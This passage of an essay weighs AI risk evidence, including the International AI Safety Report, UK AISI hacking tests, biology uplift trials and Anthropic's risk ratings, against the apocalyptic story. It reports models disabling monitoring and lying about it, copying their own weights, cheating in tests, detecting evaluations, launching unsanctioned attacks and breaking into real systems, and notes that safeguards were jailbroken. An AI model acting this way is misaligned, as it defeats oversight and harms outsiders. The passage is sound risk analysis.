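The finding that the literature is speculative also follows partly from the subject. Bareis and colleagues state at the outset that nobody can verify or falsify these futures, so any paper about them would look speculative. The anthropomorphism is different, because writers could match the search terms without claiming that machines would fear death. This fault in the papers matters because officials who want respectable sources may well cite them.

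The review wrongly credits Thiel and Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, with helping to move concern about existential risk to the centre of American policy. Both men are among the fiercest opponents of that concern. A fairer test would apply the same questions to the works each side cites most, wherever they were published. It would include the sceptics' papers, because confident predictions that AI will never escape human control are also speculative.

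## How AI risks are measured, and how the results compare with the apocalyptic story

No experiment can show how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but researchers can test several things that would have to be true first. They can check whether a model can break into a computer network, whether it ever does so unprompted, and whether safeguards stop it. The results are less speculative than most of the papers Bareis and colleagues reviewed. But they go out of date quickly, and some conclusions from early 2026 no longer held by December.

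### The steps of a risk assessment

An AI risk assessment starts with a particular harm, just as a dam assessment might start with a flood in the town below. The assessor describes how the harm could happen, tests whether the system has the abilities and tendencies this would require, examines the safeguards, and states what remains unknown.

The best-known public assessment of AI risks, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), grew out of a summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in 2023. It covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. It does not recommend any particular policy.

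Their analysis defines the harm as a loss of control that people could reverse only through extreme effort or sacrifice, or not at all. A system could cause this only if it had abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a position that gave it the chance. For example, a model that is very good at hacking but does it only on request lacks the tendency, while a model with the tendency lacks the opportunity if it can only answer questions about train times.

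For humans to lose control of an AI system, it would need several abilities that worked together outside a laboratory and over a long time. These include deceiving people, carrying out long plans, recognising a test, evading monitoring and making working copies of itself. Researchers saw crude versions of several in laboratories. When they told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

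Tendencies are harder to test. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. During training, the agent had behaved just as it would have with the right goal, so the researchers couldn't have detected the mistake by watching it then.

Opportunity depends on what people connect a system to and what they allow it to do. A model that can rent computers or move money has opportunities that a customer service chatbot doesn't. Bengio and colleagues also describe possible safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, and list the gaps in the evidence. The main one is that nobody can reliably tell whether the abilities and tendencies of today's models would grow into a real danger of people losing control of AI.

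Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for AI risks in prose, whereas climate scientists on the UN's panel attach standard labels such as "high confidence" to their findings. They call the evidence robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, and say that for others it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Even where a harm is well documented, as with AI-assisted fraud, they warn that data on how often it happens are limited. Readers can see from these descriptions why a finding is weak, which a label wouldn't show, but risks are difficult to compare without a common scale.

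The judgement about long tasks was based on evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, models were working unaided for many hours on a single attack, so that judgement needs revising.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and instructs models to attack them. Attacking one of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

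A newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated industrial control system that the earlier one had never completed, so it probably did improve.

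Both networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder one, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the network's research section in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier networks.

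The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a claim about the models' abilities, since a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. But the models could do worse against a real company, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, turned off one Windows defence for technical reasons and provided no security team. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models skip part of the attack.

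Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* points out that many real networks are less secure than the simulated one, so both statements can be true.

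Tests on real software and hardware give a less dramatic result. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra succeeded at 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### Novices in a laboratory

Many people worry that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this fear with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction on tasks that imitate making a virus, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models, with some of the usual safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

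Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about which group was better. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and based the size of the trial on those figures. With so few successes, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

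The partial results favoured AI slightly. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and people with AI usually got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A huge benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

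The effect appears much bigger on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The two studies are compatible because a chatbot can answer a written question but can't steady a novice's hands or notice that the cells look unhealthy. Models in the laboratory trial also often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, which beginners were poorly equipped to spot.

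Neither study shows what a determined group could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as an estimate of the worst case. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for four hours a day with materials that were already in the building. Having the materials on site made the task easier than it would be in real life, and the other conditions probably made it harder.

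### What a rating of "low" rests on

AI companies publish "system cards", documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment here means a model behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Anthropic also treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, and says the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. The card's summary doesn't give a number for "low", so readers can't tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a million.

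Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating from "very low" because models had broken into real organisations during tests. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have had little reason to raise it. The change also means that Anthropic had been more confident before the break-ins than the evidence justified.

The argument behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which makes eight claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, without the company knowing, is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these models, and its alignment tests. Each argument supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

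Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. For example, if the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20% (odds of 1:4) and each argument halves the odds, the four together lower them to 1:64, or about 1.5%. But if all four depend on tests that a misaligned model could recognise and pass, they count as little more than one argument, and the chance falls only to about 11%. Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the assessment's limitations.

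Outside review is still weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, so for now readers have to trust the company's account of its evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. The reviewers, who work at METR, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. They expect better access under the arrangement for outside evaluators that Anthropic announced later.

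Companies also decide which results count as dangerous. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic redefined its threshold for new biological weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help people who wanted to make such a weapon. Now it must be able to replace a scarce, world-leading expert, which is harder. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. There may be good reasons for the new definition, but a model that falls below the new threshold could still meet the old one.

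### The apocalyptic story, link by link

The apocalyptic story requires an AI system with the ability, inclination and opportunity to destroy humanity, safeguards that fail, and harm that spreads to everyone. Researchers have measured some aspect of each condition, but some of these measurements are much closer than others to what the story describes.

| Link | Measured by December 2026 | Extrapolated |
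|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models take over hardened simulated networks that nobody is defending | Defeating alert defenders everywhere and surviving attempts at shutdown |
| Tendency | Models break the rules in about 8% to 14% of one set of tests, and a few have attacked real outsiders | Pursuing a hidden goal for months against human opposition |
| Opportunity | Testers have given models internet access, sometimes by mistake | Access to enough weapons, factories or infrastructure to overpower people |
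| Failure of safeguards | Testers have found ways past the safeguards of every system in a government review | Every layer failing at once, with no chance to recover |
| Scale of harm | Break-ins at a small number of organisations | The death or permanent subjugation of humanity |

The evidence is strongest for capability, which is also changing fastest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat both trends. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. Forecasters who start from the same measurements can therefore reach very different conclusions about 2028. AI's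 ability to speed up AI research, which matters most to fears of an intelligence explosion, has lagged behind, at least by Anthropic's account. The company's measures didn't show that AI had doubled the pace of the company's research for any sustained period.

The evidence on tendency is more mixed. AISI checked five models for cheating in its hacking tests. Cheating included searching for answers online and attacking systems outside the exercise. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview cheated least, in 7.8%. Nobody had told the models to cheat. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thought training methods strongly influenced the cheating. That is encouraging, since companies can change how they train models.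 However, Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they get.

A later result, which AISI reported in September, was worse. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The models went much too far in pursuing tasks people had given them. This is dangerous, and it resembles the behavior MIRI predicts, in which a system with a goal pushes past obstacles. But it isn't evidence that a model has a long-term plan of its own, which the apocalyptic story usually requires.

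Opportunity is the link that people control most directly. The agents that broke into real organisations had internet access because someone had allowed it or set up the test badly. After one such incident in its own testing, AISI said it had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. It added that this was common in the field and that the public couldn't use the models in that form. Withdrawing access is easier than retraining a model. But businesses have commercial reasons to give agents more access, and there is little public information on how many agents can already reach critical systems.

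Safeguards have improved but still fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the true figure could be higher or lower. British testers took several hours to find a general way around one model's safeguards, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that every system tested was still vulnerable.

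Those safeguards work only on models that a company runs itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027.

Of the links in the apocalyptic story, scale has the least evidence. In Zero Energy, the models won by obtaining one administrator's password data. A criminal could use that data to do a company a lot of harm, and an attack on hospitals or power stations could kill people. Killing everyone would take several more steps, and none of the tests covers them. The evidence for the other links comes from different models in different experiments, but an apocalypse would need one system, or a group of them, to have all these properties at once.

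The measurements give much stronger support to the apocalyptic story's claim that AI is advancing quickly than to its claim that the disaster will be total and permanent. But the lack of evidence for extinction doesn't show that it is impossible, because a test of a 2026 model can't rule out what a much more capable one might do.

### Why the measurements can mislead

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reproduce written reasoning by OpenAI's o3 about whether an exercise was checking if it would deliberately do badly. In April 2026, AISI put an agent into a sealed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of the testers and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, so a good result is weaker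 evidence than it appears.

Mistaking a real system for a simulation is also dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the systems Claude broke into were real. If the models believed that attacking the simulation was the assignment, teaching them to behave well whenever they suspected a test wouldn't have helped.

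Bad behaviour is also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of those four cases. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked some tests that also had internet access. A second search, of 481 million records, found no others as serious. That is reassuring, although most of those records came from settings where the model had little chance to attack anyone.

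Tests also become too easy. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest task in AISI's main set of hacking problems takes a human expert 12 hours. By May the best models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks. AISI had to limit how much text the models could process because they otherwise succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a trend. Two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the gap became clear only when researchers wrote harder tests.

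When tests stop being informative, companies rely on people's judgement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi criticises Anthropic for releasing the model partly based on a survey of its employees, when its tests could no longer rule out a higher level of danger in automated research. The employees knew the model well, but their employer wanted to release it.

Even perfect tests could miss rare dangerous behaviour. A model that acts dangerously in 0.3% of uses would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 realistic trials without a dangerous act (0.997^1,000), so a clean record can't confidently rule out that rate. At a million uses a day, it would mean 3,000 dangerous acts daily. There is no such rate to estimate for extinction, although evidence about the steps that could lead to it can make an expert's probability better informed.

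### How much evidence a government should wait for

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who both helped write the assessment, differ in what they emphasize.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it. Governments can encourage companies to test models before release, make them disclose more about their safety work, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. If policy doesn't have to rest on evidence, legislators could end up regulating whichever danger has the most vivid story, which would favor apocalyptic ones.

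In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry about the effects of demanding evidence before taking any action. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. A high standard of proof also draws attention to harms that are easy to document and away from those that are new or hard to study. With AI, the companies that a rule would restrict own much of the evidence. Leaded petrol supports their point, because its worst effects took decades to establish.

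The two papers agree about more than their titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors also want evidence, and they propose 15 goals for regulation to help governments get it. Bommasani and colleagues don't ask governments to wait until a disaster has happened. They disagree mainly about who should carry the burden of proof in the meantime.

That burden should probably depend on what a rule costs and whether a government can reverse it. Suppose a testing requirement costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster. The requirement is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 1%, so its supporters don't have to show that the disaster is likely. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would cost far more and need much stronger evidence.

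This reasoning becomes unstable when the disaster is extinction, because an almost unlimited loss can justify almost any rule, however small the probability. Sceptics are right to distrust such a calculation, but it is also a mistake to set the probability to zero because nobody can measure it. Rules that require companies to disclose and test more avoid most of this difficulty, because they are fairly cheap and would be useful even if the fear of extinction turned out to be wrong.

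### "AI as Normal Technology" after 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to the apocalyptic story. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society the way electricity did, profoundly but over decades. Change takes this long because companies have to redesign their work around a new technology, and regulators and customers are slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay by oliviahelens, quotes their description of AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They think remaining in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

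The claim about slow change has held up fairly well. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of American workers who use AI rose from 30% to 46% in about half a year, but early studies found no effect on overall employment. The claim is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can try a new hacking tool without anyone's approval, while a hospital may need ten years to reorganise itself around AI.

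The evidence from 2026 is less favorable to the claim about control. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the year's break-ins had ordinary causes, such as badly configured tests and weak barriers, and that ordinary security could have prevented many of them. This supports their view that control requires no breakthrough. But some of the world's richest and most technically skilled companies repeatedly failed to take those precautions. After its own incident, AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Barriers that contain today's models may not contain models that invent new ways through a hardened network. The claim may still be true, but it now depends on institutions being more careful than they have been.

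On their site, AI as Normal Technology, the two found it strange that people had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing. They argued that a single product shouldn't change anyone's opinion about where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, the Zero Energy result doesn't refute them. But people who hold a view that no single result can overturn should say what would overturn it. Narayanan has apparently done so. A commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls him saying in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

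Narayanan and Kapoor have kept working on reliability. Their research listed on AI as Normal Technology includes a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser on the gap between what AI systems can do and how dependably they do it. That gap slows useful work more than it slows attacks. A hacking agent can fail four times and still get into a network on its fifth attempt, but a travel assistant that fails four times before booking the right flight leaves its user with four wrong tickets.
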